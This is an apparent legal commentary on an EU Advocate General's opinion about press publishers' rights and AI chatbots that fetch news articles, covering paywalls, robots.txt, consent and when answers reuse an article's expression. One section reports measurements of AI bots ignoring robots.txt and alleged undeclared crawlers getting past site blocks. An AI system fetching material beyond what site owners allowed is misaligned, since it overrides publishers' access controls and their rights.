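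The three-step test is also harder to pass for live retrieval. A trained model may compete with journalism in general, but an answer about this morning's ferry article competes with that article, on the day most people want to read it. The exception could reasonably cover searching for and ranking passages, but it is a poor fit for what happens once the passages go into the model's input.

#### Temporary copies

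Article 5(1) of the 2001 directive permits temporary copies that are transient or incidental and form an integral and essential part of a technological process. The copies must have no independent economic significance, and their only purpose must be to enable a lawful use or to let an intermediary pass material between other people over a network.

A system that fetches an article, writes an answer and deletes the text seconds later has a good claim to this exception. Copyright does not protect facts, so an answer that reports only facts is a lawful use. In the second *Infopaq* decision (C-302/10), from 2012, the Court similarly accepted that copying to help people write summaries of newspaper articles could serve a lawful use, because the law did not restrict the summaries.

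The first *Infopaq* judgment is less helpful. It requires the process to delete a transient copy automatically once the copy has served its purpose. A provider that keeps an article for hours in case someone else asks about it would struggle to meet this requirement, and a long-lived search index would almost certainly fail it. Publishers can also argue that the copies have economic significance of their own, since the provider earns money from answers it could not write without them. This argument is weaker than it first seems, however, because in *Infopaq* the Court looked for a profit beyond the profit from the lawful use itself.

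The temporary-copies exception does not apply if the answer infringes by repeating too much of the article's form of expression, because the copies behind it then no longer serve a lawful use. Szpunar similarly considers whether access was lawful and what the answer takes from the article. A judge who wanted to base Szpunar's result on an existing exception would probably find the temporary-copies exception easier to use than the one for text and data mining (TDM).

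Which exception applies matters because a publisher can opt out of the text and data mining exception but not the temporary-copies exception. If a ten-second fetch falls under the temporary-copies exception, a machine-readable opt-out would not by itself make the fetch unlawful, and the publisher would need to restrict access to prevent it. In the Court's summary, Szpunar's proposed answer does not name an exception for the copies he would permit or limit how long a provider may keep them.

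### Objections to the distinction

The European Copyright Society warned the Court that the Budapest court had confused a chatbot, a language model and a search engine. The Society said the Budapest court had also mixed questions about training with questions about the chatbot's answers, and had not consistently kept to the press publishers' right. It suggested that, if the Court took the case at all, it should answer questions 1 and 4 together. The Society feared that a rash ruling would push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service, while creators' consent and their share of the revenue remain unresolved.

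Szpunar clears up most of the confusion. He describes the Gemini chatbot separately from the Gemini language models, considers questions 1 and 4 together, and asks the Court to leave training aside. But he could not supply the missing facts, so he still had to presume what the chatbot did when analysing retrieval. He also discusses training at length, for every kind of protected work, although the Society wanted the Court to avoid such broad conclusions.

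Szpunar's remarks at the hearing worried Guadamuz, who took the exchange as a proposal to stop separating inputs (training) from outputs (answers). Szpunar had asked Google which country's law should apply, and its counsel replied that each act needs its own analysis. Szpunar then cited *Acacia*, a design rights case, and suggested that a court may have to look at the whole series of actions behind an infringement to decide where the damage occurred. Google objected that copyright consists of separate rights, and cited *Austro-Mechana*, a cloud storage case. Szpunar answered that *Austro-Mechana* concerned private copying.

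Szpunar's analogy was a book that someone copies without permission in one country and distributes in another. Guadamuz thinks this misdescribes training, which produces a model that, in his account, contains no copies as such. He prefers the analogy of someone who reads a book in one country and recites or summarises it in another. He argues that if courts treated training and answering as a single stage, they could find that an answer was a copy because of what was in the training data, even if the answer repeated nobody's expression. Training may also be lawful where it takes place, for example as fair use.

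The written opinion removes most of this worry. Szpunar's tests for retrieval do not depend on how the provider trained its model, so the training data does not make an answer a copy. He does connect the fetched article with the answer based on it, often produced within seconds, since both how the system got the article and how the answer is worded bear on the reproduction right. But Guadamuz's objection was about models and training data.

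### One article, three uses

Suppose the local paper's ferry article is free to read, the journalist has transferred the copyright to the paper, and the paper has not opted out of anything. Google's bot copies the article into the search index one morning, and a user asks the chatbot about the ferry that afternoon. A few months later, a developer trains a new model on the article.

Training a model does not engage the press publishers' right, because it is not an online use. It does involve copying articles in which a newspaper has copyright, but the text and data mining (TDM) exception normally permits this. The exception would not apply if the newspaper had opted out in a machine-readable form before the developer collected the article. The newspaper could then sue for copyright infringement, at least if the copying took place in the EU.

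The Budapest court did not ask about ordinary search indexing, and Szpunar does not propose a separate test for it. The press publishers' right does not cover a normal search result, which is a link and perhaps a very short extract. But Szpunar does not accept that the publisher agreed to chatbot use by leaving its page open to the search bot. Schrepel reports that Szpunar notes at point 227 that a site may suffer in search results if it blocks Google's shared bots.

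If the chatbot takes the article from the index instead of requesting it again, the same test should apply to its answer, because the user receives the same text. Google would find it harder to argue that the stored copy is temporary, since it made that copy hours earlier and kept it for search.

The live fetch in the afternoon is an online use, so the press publishers' right applies. If the chatbot replies that the ferry stopped on Tuesday because of a crack in the hull, the newspaper has no claim, because the page was open and the answer contains only facts. If the answer retells the article so closely that the user has no reason to open it, the provider can infringe even though the page was free to read. If the newspaper had put the article behind an effective paywall and the system had bypassed it, the provider could infringe even with the one-line answer.

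## When does fetching an article infringe?

Under the Advocate General's proposal, fetching an article can infringe the press publishers' right if the system reached it unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, even if the user never sees any of its text. Fetching an open page to report its facts does not infringe. The hard cases are pages that anyone can read in a browser but that the publisher has told bots not to fetch.

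### The copies behind an answer

Google argues that Gemini does not store or retrieve copies of articles, according to William Fry. Szpunar accepts only that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) "may" involve technical reproductions, the copies a system makes before it shows an answer. Systems differ, so the Budapest court would have to find out what Google's did.

The fetched page and the passages that go into the model's input are the copies most likely to infringe. A passage of a few words might count as a very short extract, which the right does not cover, but the system has normally copied the whole page by then. Embeddings are more doubtful because nobody can read a list of numbers as an article, though publishers could point out that the reproduction right covers copying "by any means and in any form". The status of embeddings matters little, since the system needs the text before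 it can compute them. A chatbot that uses only the short extracts in a list of search results, without opening any page, may make no relevant copy of its own.

Under the Advocate General's proposal, the provider may make these copies freely if it accessed the article lawfully and the answer only reports facts. The copies become legally relevant if the access was unlawful or the answer recognisably reuses the article.

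The same text in the same memory can be lawful or unlawful depending on what happens before and after, and the purpose of the right partly explains why. If the right protects the investment in an article and leaves the news free, a copy that only helps someone learn the news does little harm to that investment. Human readers make such copies too. In *Public Relations Consultants Association* (C-360/13), a 2014 case about online media monitoring, the Court held that people reading a web page do not need permission for the copies their browser makes on the screen and in its cache.

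Publishers can reasonably reply that a company copying articles to run a commercial service is not much like a reader, and that the reproduction right expressly includes temporary copies. On that view, every fetch needs permission unless an exception applies. The judges might well agree with the Advocate General's result but still require the company to meet an exception's conditions, such as deleting the copies promptly.

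### Unlawful access

The Advocate General's main example of unlawful access is bypassing effective technical measures that restrict either access to an article or scraping (automated copying by bots). The Court of Justice of the European Union introduces this example with "in particular", so there may be other kinds of unlawful access.

Article 6(3) of the 2001 copyright directive defines an effective technical measure. The measure must be a technology designed, in its normal operation, to prevent or restrict acts that the rightholder has not authorised. It is effective if the rightholder controls use of the material through an access control or a protection process, such as encryption, that achieves its purpose. The Court relied on this definition in *VG Bild-Kunst*, the framing case, and would probably do so again.

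A protection measure can be "effective" even if someone circumvents it, because otherwise the ban on circumvention would never apply to a successful attempt. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (C-355/12), a 2014 case about games consoles, the Court read the definition broadly but told national courts to consider whether a less intrusive measure would have protected the rightholder equally well. A publisher's measure therefore does not need to be the strongest on the market to qualify.

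#### Paywalls and logins

A paywall is the clearest case of access control, because the publisher withholds the article from anyone who has not paid. It is also the only measure the Court names as an example.

Many publishers, however, let search engines' bots read paywalled articles so that the articles appear in search results. If Google's bot collects a full article this way and the chatbot later uses the stored text, Google has not bypassed the paywall, because the publisher let the bot in. The publisher would say that it allowed access only for search. The words "in particular" leave room to treat this as unlawful access, but the claim is weaker than it would be if the bot had bypassed the paywall.

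Cornelißen adds login areas to the barriers that a bot must not get round. This is his own reading of the opinion, and it fits the directive's definition, since a password check controls access whether or not the account costs money. A subscriber who asks an AI assistant to summarise an article open in their browser is in a different position because they have lawful access. Passing the text to an AI company may breach the subscription terms, but that is not the same as circumventing a technical measure.

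#### Blocks on bots

Some sites are free for people to read but block bots, either through their own server or through a security company that filters their traffic. Rijo reads the opinion as covering these blocks as well as paywalls, and the Court's mention of scraping supports that reading.

A publisher should be able to exclude bots from a page that anyone can read. A provider could object that such a page has no access control, but *VG Bild-Kunst* suggests that this objection would fail, because the Court gave effect to measures against framing images that were also free to view. The provider might still argue that a particular block was too weak to count as effective, and a national court would have to decide that on technical evidence.

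#### If the answer gives only facts

The Court's press release joins the factors of lawful access and recognisable reuse with "and", which could mean that a publisher has to show both that the access was unlawful and that the reuse is recognisable. Schrepel reads the factors as alternatives, as do Rijo and Cornelißen. Their reading makes more sense, because a publisher that always had to prove recognisable reuse would gain nothing from also proving unlawful access.

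Circumvention alone appears to be enough to infringe. If a system gets past the local paper's paywall and reports only why the ferry stopped, the answer itself is lawful, but the copy the provider made to produce it can infringe the reproduction right. The provider has not made the article available to the public, because no user received any of its protected text.

One objection is that this gives publishers some control over facts, which the right was not supposed to do. A provider that bypasses the paywall is liable for a sentence that any subscriber could post online without permission. The answer must be that the publisher controls only this way of obtaining the facts, and the provider can still get them from a press conference or another newspaper. According to Schrepel, the Advocate General also argues at point 234 that chatbots which circumvent access restrictions threaten publishers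 economically and add little value.

Existing law supports the same conclusion. The text and data mining (TDM) exception requires lawful access. In *Filmspeler* (C-527/15), a 2017 case about a media player with links to pirate sites, the Court refused to apply the temporary-copies exception to copies made while streaming from those sites. A provider that gets round a paywall would struggle to rely on either exception.

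### Is robots.txt a technical measure?

A site's robots.txt file lists the pages that bots should not fetch, but the server does not enforce the list. If a bot requests a listed page anyway, the server sends it unless the site has a separate block.

The Advocate General accepts the file as an opt-out from training. European courts have also ruled on opt-outs, in the HowardsHome case and in a Hamburg dispute. In Hamburg, a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI training, over a photo from an agency's website whose terms forbade automated downloading. The regional court suggested in September 2024 that a sentence in ordinary language could be machine-readable, because software can now interpret it. The appeal court decided in December 2025 that the sentence in the agency's terms was not machine-readable, because LAION had copied the photo in 2021 and nobody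 had shown that software at the time could interpret such a sentence.

All these decisions concern whether a publisher had validly opted out of mining. As far as is publicly known, no European court has decided whether a chatbot that fetches a page that robots.txt disallows has accessed it unlawfully.

A publisher may opt out of training without addressing live fetching. OpenAI, for example, uses one bot, GPTBot, to collect training material and another, ChatGPT-User, to open pages needed to answer a user's question. A publisher that excludes only GPTBot has not stated whether ChatGPT-User may fetch its pages. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a new joint robots.txt signal against AI training, but the signal does not cover live fetching.

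There are good reasons to think that robots.txt is not an effective technical measure:

- The technical standard for robots.txt, published in 2022 as RFC 9309, states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation.
- Article 4 of Directive 2019/790 treats lawful access and the opt-out as separate conditions. If ignoring an opt-out made access unlawful, the second condition would be largely redundant.
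- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, from July 2025, makes the same separation. In its copyright chapter, paywalls come under the commitment not to circumvent technical measures, and robots.txt under the commitment to respect opt-outs.
- In *VG Bild-Kunst* the Court held that a rightholder can limit its consent to framing only through effective technical measures. It wanted to avoid uncertainty about what the rightholder had permitted.

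In December 2025, a US judge reached the same conclusion under American law in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. European courts do not have to follow that decision, but the comparison also fits the European definition.

Publishers can still argue that ignoring a clear prohibition is unlawful access even without circumvention. The Court in *VG Bild-Kunst* was worried about individual internet users, who may find it hard to tell what a rightholder has forbidden, but a bot can check robots.txt in a fraction of a second. In *Session-ID* (2010), Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a map website against links that bypassed its start page. It held that the site's technical measure did not have to be effective in the strict sense, as long as it made the owner's wishes recognisable. That decision is harder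 to rely on since *VG Bild-Kunst*, but the words "in particular" would allow the judges to accept the publishers' argument.

The wording of the opinion helps publishers a little more. At point 227, as quoted by Schrepel, the Advocate General mentions "a protocol such as 'Robots.txt' or other measures designed to block those bots", which groups robots.txt with measures that actually block bots. But he is discussing consent there, and a passing phrase is weak support for a rule that would affect most news sites. On balance, a robots.txt rule alone probably does not make a live fetch unlawful, and a publisher that wants to be safe needs a block that the server enforces.

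If the judges decided that the TDM exception permits live fetching, a robots.txt file that covered the right bot would also work as an opt-out from fetching. The provider would then need the temporary-copies exception instead.

### Do AI companies respect the blocks?

AI companies do not all accept that robots.txt applies to live fetching. In late 2025, OpenAI stated in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a user starts the request. Google's documentation described its own user-triggered fetchers in similar terms, but Anthropic told site owners they could use robots.txt to block Claude-User, its equivalent fetcher. A company may therefore follow its own published policy and still fetch a page that the publisher has disallowed.

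The measurements below date from 2025, and behaviour may have changed since. They also measure two different things, since some count requests that ignored robots.txt and others test what happens when a site enforces a block.

TollBit analysed traffic logs from its publisher customers for its *State of the Bots* reports and found that 13.26 percent of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit sells a service that lets publishers charge AI bots for access, so it gains if publishers conclude that robots.txt does not work. The percentage is also hard to interpret because it is a share of all AI bots' requests, so it can rise when more publishers disallow more bots, even if no bot changes its behaviour.

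The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare ran a more direct test in August 2025. It set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and asked AI services about the content. Perplexity's answer engine gave detailed information about the sites. Cloudflare attributed this to undeclared bots, which it estimated made three to six million requests a day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared ones. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped when robots.txt disallowed it and when it met an enforced block.

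Perplexity disputed the result, saying that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed another company's traffic to it and that an assistant acting for a user is not a crawler (a bot that collects pages in bulk). Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, because it sells tools for blocking bots and had a month earlier launched a service for charging them. Cloudflare tested ChatGPT before OpenAI changed its documentation on robots.txt, so the test is poor evidence of what ChatGPT does now.

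Researchers with no such product to sell also found uneven compliance. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 130 self-declared bots in their university's web logs over 40 days, changing the robots.txt rules to see how the bots reacted. Bots complied less often with stricter rules, and AI search bots were among those that rarely checked the file. But the study covered only one university's websites, so its results may not hold for news sites, and a bot that never checks the file may be following its owner's policy on user requests.

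None of these figures measures the rate of infringement. If robots.txt is not an effective technical measure, most of the requests that TollBit counted could be lawful. Evidence about enforced blocks and paywalls is much more relevant to unlawful access, but there is less of it. A publisher will usually need its own server logs, because an industry average cannot show that a particular provider fetched a particular article.

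### Does leaving a page open mean consent?

Google argued that a publisher that leaves its articles open has implicitly consented to their use by chatbots. Like Company accepts that it consented to appearing in Google's search engine (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on copyright rules applying to AI chatbot*, 2025), but says this consent does not extend to the chatbot.

The Advocate General sides with Like Company on this. According to Schrepel, he relies at point 227 on Google's use of the same bots for search and for the chatbot, which means that blocking them may hurt a site in search results. A page that is open to Google's bots therefore shows that the publisher wants to be found through search, but not that it agrees to a chatbot answering in its place. At point 159 he describes the older bargain of the web, in which sites let bots visit and received readers in return.

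Google's position has some support in national law. In its 2010 *Vorschaubilder* decision, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an artist who put pictures online without blocking search engines had consented to Google showing them as thumbnails. But thumbnails were an ordinary part of image search, and they led people to the artist's website. It is harder to say that someone who put an article online in July 2023 expected a chatbot to retell it.

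The Court of Justice has been stricter. In *Soulier and Doke* (C-301/15, 2016), a case about a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books, it accepted that consent can be implicit, but only if authors are actually informed of the future use and how they can prohibit it. In *Renckhoff* (C-161/17, 2018), a school had copied a photo from a travel website, where anyone could view it, and posted it on its own site. The Court held that the school needed the photographer's permission.

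Google could reply that publishers can now refuse the chatbot without leaving search. In September 2023 it introduced Google-Extended, an entry in robots.txt. Its documentation later described this control as covering grounding in the Gemini app as well as training, with no effect on a site's place in Google Search. That weakens the reasoning at point 227 for more recent articles, but it helps Google little with the dolphin article, which appeared two months before the control existed. Under *Soulier and Doke*, a publisher's failure to use a setting would show consent only if the publisher knew that the setting existed and what using it would refuse.

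#### No consent, but no claim either

A provider needs a publisher's consent only for acts that the law reserves to the publisher. Under the Advocate General's approach, fetching an open page to report its facts is not such an act, so the publisher's lack of consent does not make it an infringement. Similarly, a newspaper cannot sue rival reporters for reading its website without its agreement.

Like Company is roughly in this position, since its site has no paywall. Unless it can show that Google's system bypassed some other restriction, it has no claim over the fetching alone. The rejection of Google's implied consent argument still helps Like Company if an answer recognisably reuses an article, because Google could not defend the answer by saying that the page was open.

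### Four versions of the ferry article

In each of these cases, a chatbot fetches the local paper's article about the ferry within the two-year term of protection and answers with only the facts.

If the page is open and robots.txt allows the bot, the fetch does not infringe. The newspaper has not consented to the chatbot's use of the article, but the provider does not need its consent. A notice forbidding AI companies to read the site would make no difference, unless the judges allow fetching under an exception with an opt-out.

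If robots.txt disallows the bot and the server delivers the page anyway, the fetch probably does not infringe either, though this is the least certain of the four cases. The newspaper's best arguments are that access can be unlawful without circumvention, and that robots.txt is a valid opt-out from the TDM exception. The newspaper should check that its rule names the bot that made the request, because a rule against a training bot would not help if a different bot fetched the page.

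If a newspaper's server refuses the bot and the provider copies the article from the site anyway, the copy probably infringes, even if anyone could read the page for free. The newspaper would need to prove that the block was working at the time and that the provider bypassed it. An answer containing the same facts proves very little, because the chatbot may have found them on another site. If the bot stops at the block and the chatbot answers from a different newspaper's report, the first newspaper has no claim.

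In the last case, the chatbot finds a paywalled article that someone has copied onto another website without permission. The provider has not circumvented the newspaper's paywall, so the main example of unlawful access does not apply. But the Advocate General would not let developers collect training material from obviously illegal sources, and under *Filmspeler*, the temporary-copies exception does not cover people who stream from such sources. By analogy, fetching from a known pirate site is probably unlawful access. It is much less clear whether fetching from an ordinary-looking blog is unlawful, because the provider may have no way of knowing that the blogger lacked permission. The newspaper can ask for the copy to be removed and tell the provider about it, after which the provider could hardly claim ignorance. If the other website had a licence to republish the article and left it open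 to bots, the fetch would be as lawful as in the first case.

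## When does the answer itself infringe?

Under the Advocate General's proposal, an answer infringes the press publishers' right if it recognisably reuses an article's form of expression, to such an extent that the user no longer needs the original. An answer that only reports facts does not infringe, even if the user then has no reason to visit the site. If a chatbot's answers about an article systematically reuse its form of expression to that extent, the provider generally also infringes the right of making available to the public.

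### Recognisable reuse

An article's form of expression includes its wording and the reporter's choices about where to begin, which details to include, what order to put them in and what to compare them with. A chatbot can copy many of these choices while changing most of the words.

It is unclear whether recognisability and substitution (the user no longer needing the original) are two requirements or one. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarises the test as reuse that is recognisable "to such an extent" that the user can do without the article, which sounds like one requirement with a high threshold. Cornelißen's paraphrase, "recognisable and so extensive", sounds more like two. Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026) opens by saying that a provider infringes if its answer becomes a substitute for reading the article.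 That statement alone is too broad, because a one-line factual answer can also substitute for reading the article.

The two readings usually give the same result. For example, a chatbot might quote one memorable sentence from a 5,000-word investigation. Anyone who knew the piece would recognise the sentence, but it could not replace reading the investigation, so the answer does not infringe under either reading.

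The two readings lead to different results when an answer paraphrases all the important facts and adds one recognisable sentence from the article. The user no longer needs the original, but only because of the facts. If recognisability and substitution were separate requirements, this answer would meet both. If the substitution has to result from reusing the form of expression, the answer does not infringe. The second reading is better, because under the first, one borrowed sentence would give the publisher control over a page of facts. The words "to such an extent" also support the second reading.

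It is also unclear who has to recognise the article. Someone who asks a chatbot about the news has usually not read the original, so they cannot recognise it in the answer. A court would presumably compare the two texts itself. Whether the answer substitutes for the article also depends on the reader. A commuter who wants to know whether the ferry is running needs one line, while someone interested in how the crew found the damage needs most of the article. The test would be more predictable if courts asked what an ordinary reader would get from the article, and whether the answer supplies that by telling the story the way the article does.

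#### Paraphrase

Rijo reports that, according to the opinion, paraphrasing does not by itself prevent an answer from infringing. If it did, the right would give almost no protection against language models, which can easily replace every word of an article with a synonym. A provider could instruct its model to reword everything and still supply essentially the same article.

Translation raises the same problem. If a user in Vienna asks in German about a Hungarian article, the answer may share no words with the article except names, yet still follow it sentence by sentence. Under the Advocate General's reasoning, the change of language should not matter.

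Natalia Lener-Bobek, a technology lawyer who commented on the opinion for Rzeczpospolita, thinks a chatbot may freely report an event in its own words, but infringes once its answer copies the text's style and layout so closely that the reader can skip the source. She seems right about layout, in the sense of how the story is arranged. Style is more doubtful, because copyright does not normally protect a manner of writing as such. A chatbot that wrote about the ferry in a reporter's dry tone would not be copying any particular article just by doing so.

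An American court has faced a similar question. Fourteen publishers sued the AI company Cohere in New York over what they called substitutive summaries, which its system wrote from their articles. Cohere asked the judge to dismiss that part of the case because the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. In November 2025 she refused, finding that some of the examples went well beyond reciting facts by lifting expression directly or following an article's organisation. She was applying American copyright law and decided only that the claim could proceed, but she also looked beyond whether the sentences were identical.

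Combining sources makes infringement less likely. Chatbots often write one answer from several reports of the same event. The more evenly the answer draws on those reports, the harder it is to recognise any one newspaper's way of telling the story. The risk is highest for a local story that only one site has covered, because the model has only one text to follow.

### The Court's earlier tests for partial copying

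The European Copyright Society saw the reference as an opportunity for the Court to develop an infringement test for AI outputs. The Court already has two tests for partial copying, from *Infopaq* and *Pelham*, and the Advocate General's proposal is closer to the *Pelham* test.

*Infopaq* (C-5/08, 2009) concerned a Danish company that scanned newspapers for words its customers had chosen. For each match, it printed the word with the five words on either side, eleven in all. The Court reasoned that even such a short extract can express the author's own intellectual creation, because a writer can be creative in choosing, ordering and combining words, even though nobody owns the individual words. It left the Danish court to decide whether these extracts did so.

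The Court also noted that a customer could receive several extracts from the same article, which together might reconstruct long passages. The same can happen when a user asks a chatbot follow-up questions. A user who asks what happened, then who found the damage, then what she said about it, may receive most of the article over several answers. A court that looked at each answer separately would miss how much of the article the user received in total.

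*Infopaq* fits the press publishers' right imperfectly because its test is based on the author's creativity, which the publishers' right does not require. *Pelham* (C-476/17, 2019), the case about the two-second Kraftwerk sample, fits better because a record producer's right also protects an investment, whether or not the recording is original. The Court allowed samples that listeners can no longer recognise, which left room for artistic freedom without threatening the producer's chance of a return on the investment.

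Szpunar's test is easier on users of protected material than *Pelham*. Under *Pelham*, taking two seconds of a drum pattern can infringe if a listener recognises them, even though they do not replace the song. For news articles, Szpunar requires the reuse to be recognisable and also to go far enough to replace the original. *CV-Online Latvia* (C-762/19, 2021), in which he was also the Advocate General, offers some precedent for this additional requirement. The case concerned a search engine that indexed job advertisements from another company's database. The Court held that such use infringes the database maker's right only if it puts the return on the maker's investment at risk.

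For copyright, the Court combined the two tests in *Mio/konektra*, the furniture case. Rosati reports that it kept the originality test from *Infopaq* and, as a safeguard, added a requirement at paragraph 86 that the copied original choices also be recognisable in the later work. She doubts that this works better than *Infopaq* alone. If the judges in *Like Company* took recognisability from these cases and dropped the substitution requirement, chatbots could reproduce much less without infringing. Three distinctive sentences from a long investigation could then infringe, unless they counted as a very short extract.

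#### Very short extracts

The exclusion for individual words and very short extracts applies whatever test the Court chooses. Two member states have defined it in terms close to Szpunar's. Under French law, very short extracts undermine the publisher's right if they replace the publication or spare the reader from consulting it. In Italy, an extract counts as very short only if the reader still needs to consult the whole article.

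Under these definitions, the permitted length depends on the article. Twenty words are a small part of a long feature but may be the whole of a two-sentence news item. A chatbot provider that lets its system copy up to, say, 25 words from any source would therefore be fairly safe with features and less safe with short items. But if the words copied from a short item state the facts in the only natural way, they may contain hardly any expression that can be protected.

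A provider whose answer would otherwise infringe could try to rely on an exception. Quotation is the obvious candidate, but in *Pelham* the Court required the person quoting to enter into a dialogue with the earlier work. An answer that retells a news story in place of the article does not comment on or criticise the article. Pastiche is an even less likely defence for answers to ordinary questions about the news, though it might help a user who asks for the ferry story as a mock-heroic poem. The Court gave a binding interpretation of that exception in *Pelham II*, according to *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026) from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk.

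### Making available to the public

One answer can be a reproduction without making the article available to the public, since the answer goes to one person. Szpunar proposes that the provider generally also infringes the right of making available to the public if the article's form of expression is "systematically" recognisable, to the extent already described, in the answers to users' queries about the article. He considers whether the chatbot gives access to the article, whether a public has that access, and whether the provider uses specific technical means or reaches a new public.

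In *Svensson* (C-466/12), a 2014 case about links to Swedish newspaper articles, the Court held that access requires only that people can get the material, whether or not they do. If a chatbot gave one user a near-copy of the ferry article and everyone else a two-line summary, the public would have little opportunity to read the article. But if anyone who asks about the ferry gets the near-copy, people can obtain the article's form of expression at a time and place they choose, much as they could from a website.

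The Court has defined a public as an indeterminate and fairly large number of potential recipients. A popular chatbot has that many users, even though each conversation is private. The Court also counts people who have access one after another, so users need not ask at the same moment.

"Systematically" is hard to apply because language models usually have some randomness in how they pick each token, so the same question can produce a close retelling one time and a loose summary the next. The Court's press release gives no percentage. Close retellings in nine out of ten relevant queries would surely be systematic and one in a thousand surely not, but one in five could be judged either way. The proportion should be of queries about the article, not of all queries to the chatbot, because otherwise a service with a billion users could closely retell a local paper's articles many times a day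 without this counting as systematic.

#### A new public or a new technical means

*Svensson* gives some support to Google's argument that its chatbot reached no new public. In that case, the Court held that a link to a freely accessible article needs no permission, because the newspaper had already made the article available to all internet users.

However, if a service uses a different technical means from the original publication, it does not matter whether the public is new. In *ITV Broadcasting* (C-607/11, 2013), a company streamed free television channels over the internet to viewers who could legally watch them on a television set. The Court still required the broadcasters' permission, because an internet stream is a different means from a terrestrial broadcast. Publishers could argue that a chatbot, which fetches and rewrites a page, is also a different means from a website. Google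 could reply that both reach the reader over the internet, which the Court treated as a single technical means in *Svensson*.

Publishers can more easily argue that there is a new public because of *Renckhoff*, in which a school reposted a photo from a travel site. The Court held that the photographer had only the travel site's visitors in mind, so visitors to the school's site were a new public. It treated links differently because if the photographer takes the original photo offline, a link to it stops working but a copy on another site stays up.

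A chatbot falls between a link and a copy. If a publisher deletes an article, a later live fetch will fail. But the user receives the text from the provider's servers without visiting the publisher's site, and a stored version may outlast the page. This makes the chatbot more like the school than a link. Szpunar's opinion in *Streamz* also supports that view because, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he treats the reuse of an article already online as a separate act.

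Two other authorities support this view. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that distributing AI outputs, especially through public interfaces, may be a communication to the public, the wider category that includes making available. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. It held that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics and made them available to the public through ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts. The model had memorised the lyrics in training rather than fetching them live, but users received the protected text just as they would from a service that retrieves it.

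### The dolphin summary

Rijo reports that, in the article, Kozsó said he had dreamed for more than 20 years of putting freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton. According to the Budapest court's account, reproduced in Wolters Kluwer's commentary, the article also referred to Like Company's other reports about him, which covered his time in hospital, his interests, a prison sentence in the United States and a fine for stealing electricity.

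An unknown user later asked the chatbot for a summary of the article in Hungarian. It answered that the dolphins would live in a special pool at Tihany, on a peninsula in the lake. It said the pool would measure 25 by 15 metres, be 5 metres deep and hold 1,000 cubic metres. It added that some critics feared the animals would not adapt and the construction would harm the environment. Rijo reports that none of this was in the article. The measurements are also inconsistent, because a pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

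According to Rzeczpospolita, Like Company says this answer contained an extensive summary and fragments of the article, and was so thorough that it replaced reading the article. Google calls the answer mostly hallucination. The Budapest court described it as a detailed response that included information from Like Company's news sites. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its summary of the request, describes the case as being about text "partially identical" to the publisher's website.

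Szpunar leaves the final assessment to the Budapest court, but he thinks the example does not appear to meet his test. The pool, its dimensions and the critics were not in the article, so they cannot reproduce its form of expression. Kozsó's plan is a fact, not a form of expression. Because much of the summary was wrong, a user who wanted to know what the site had reported would still need to read the article. There was no paywall to bypass, and one exchange cannot show that the chatbot's answers were systematically close to the article.

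The user had also named the website and asked for a summary of that article. Few ordinary requests seem more likely to produce a close retelling, but the chatbot's answer included a pool that it had made up.

The invented details help Google under this test. That may seem perverse, because users who believed the summary had no more reason to visit the site than if it had been accurate, and some may have thought the site had reported a pool that nobody had planned. But the press publishers' right does not protect a publisher against false statements about its articles. For that, the publisher would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on reputation or unfair competition.

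Like Company's claim covers almost a year of answers, so the company could still win with a better example. It would need an exchange in which the chatbot closely retold one of the company's articles, and preferably evidence that other users got similar answers.

### Three answers about the ferry

Suppose the local paper's article about the ferry is open to everyone and reads as follows:

> For nineteen years the 7.15 ferry took children across the lake to school. On Tuesday it stayed tied to the jetty, and forty of them stood in the rain looking at it. An hour earlier Anna Varga, a deckhand, had been mopping the engine room and could not get the floor dry. Under the paint she found a crack in the hull as long as her forearm. Inspectors have stopped the ferry for three weeks. A bus now takes the children round the shore, in fifty minutes instead of twelve. "Better late than wet," said Varga.

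A user asks why the ferry has stopped. The chatbot fetches the article lawfully and gives one of three answers.

#### Bare facts

The ferry has been out of service since Tuesday because of a crack in the hull. It should be back in about three weeks. A replacement bus runs along the shore and takes 50 minutes.

This answer does not infringe. The newspaper may well lose visits, since most people who asked the question will not open the article now. But the answer leaves out the children on the jetty and the deckhand with her mop, and it starts with the closure, as almost anyone answering the question would. Both texts use the phrase "a crack in the hull" because that is the normal way to describe one.

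#### Close paraphrase

> For almost twenty years, pupils had taken the 7.15 boat across the lake to school. This Tuesday it stayed at its mooring while about forty of them stood in the rain and stared at it. An hour earlier, a deckhand, Anna Varga, had been cleaning the engine room, but the floor kept getting wet. Under the paint she found a split in the hull as long as her forearm. Inspectors then stopped the service for three weeks, and the pupils go around the lake by bus, which takes fifty minutes instead of twelve. Varga thinks it is better to arrive late than soaked.

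This answer probably infringes, and its readers have no reason to open the article. It shares hardly any phrases with the article, but it begins with the same scene, goes back an hour at the same point, uses the same detail about the forearm and ends with a reworded version of the same joke.

Google would still have an argument, because the forty children, the rain and the length of the crack are all facts, which anyone may repeat. The newspaper would have to rely on the reporter's selection and order of these facts, and on the comparison with a forearm. That should be enough here because the reporter told the story in an unusual way. If the article had opened with the closure, the cause and the expected date of repair, as most news reports would, a close paraphrase would look much like the bare facts, and the newspaper's case would be weak.

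#### Near-verbatim copy

> For nineteen years the 7.15 ferry took children across the lake to school. On Tuesday it stayed tied to the jetty, and forty children stood in the rain looking at it. Deckhand Anna Varga had found a crack in the hull as long as her forearm. Inspectors have stopped the ferry for three weeks, and a bus now takes the children round the shore.

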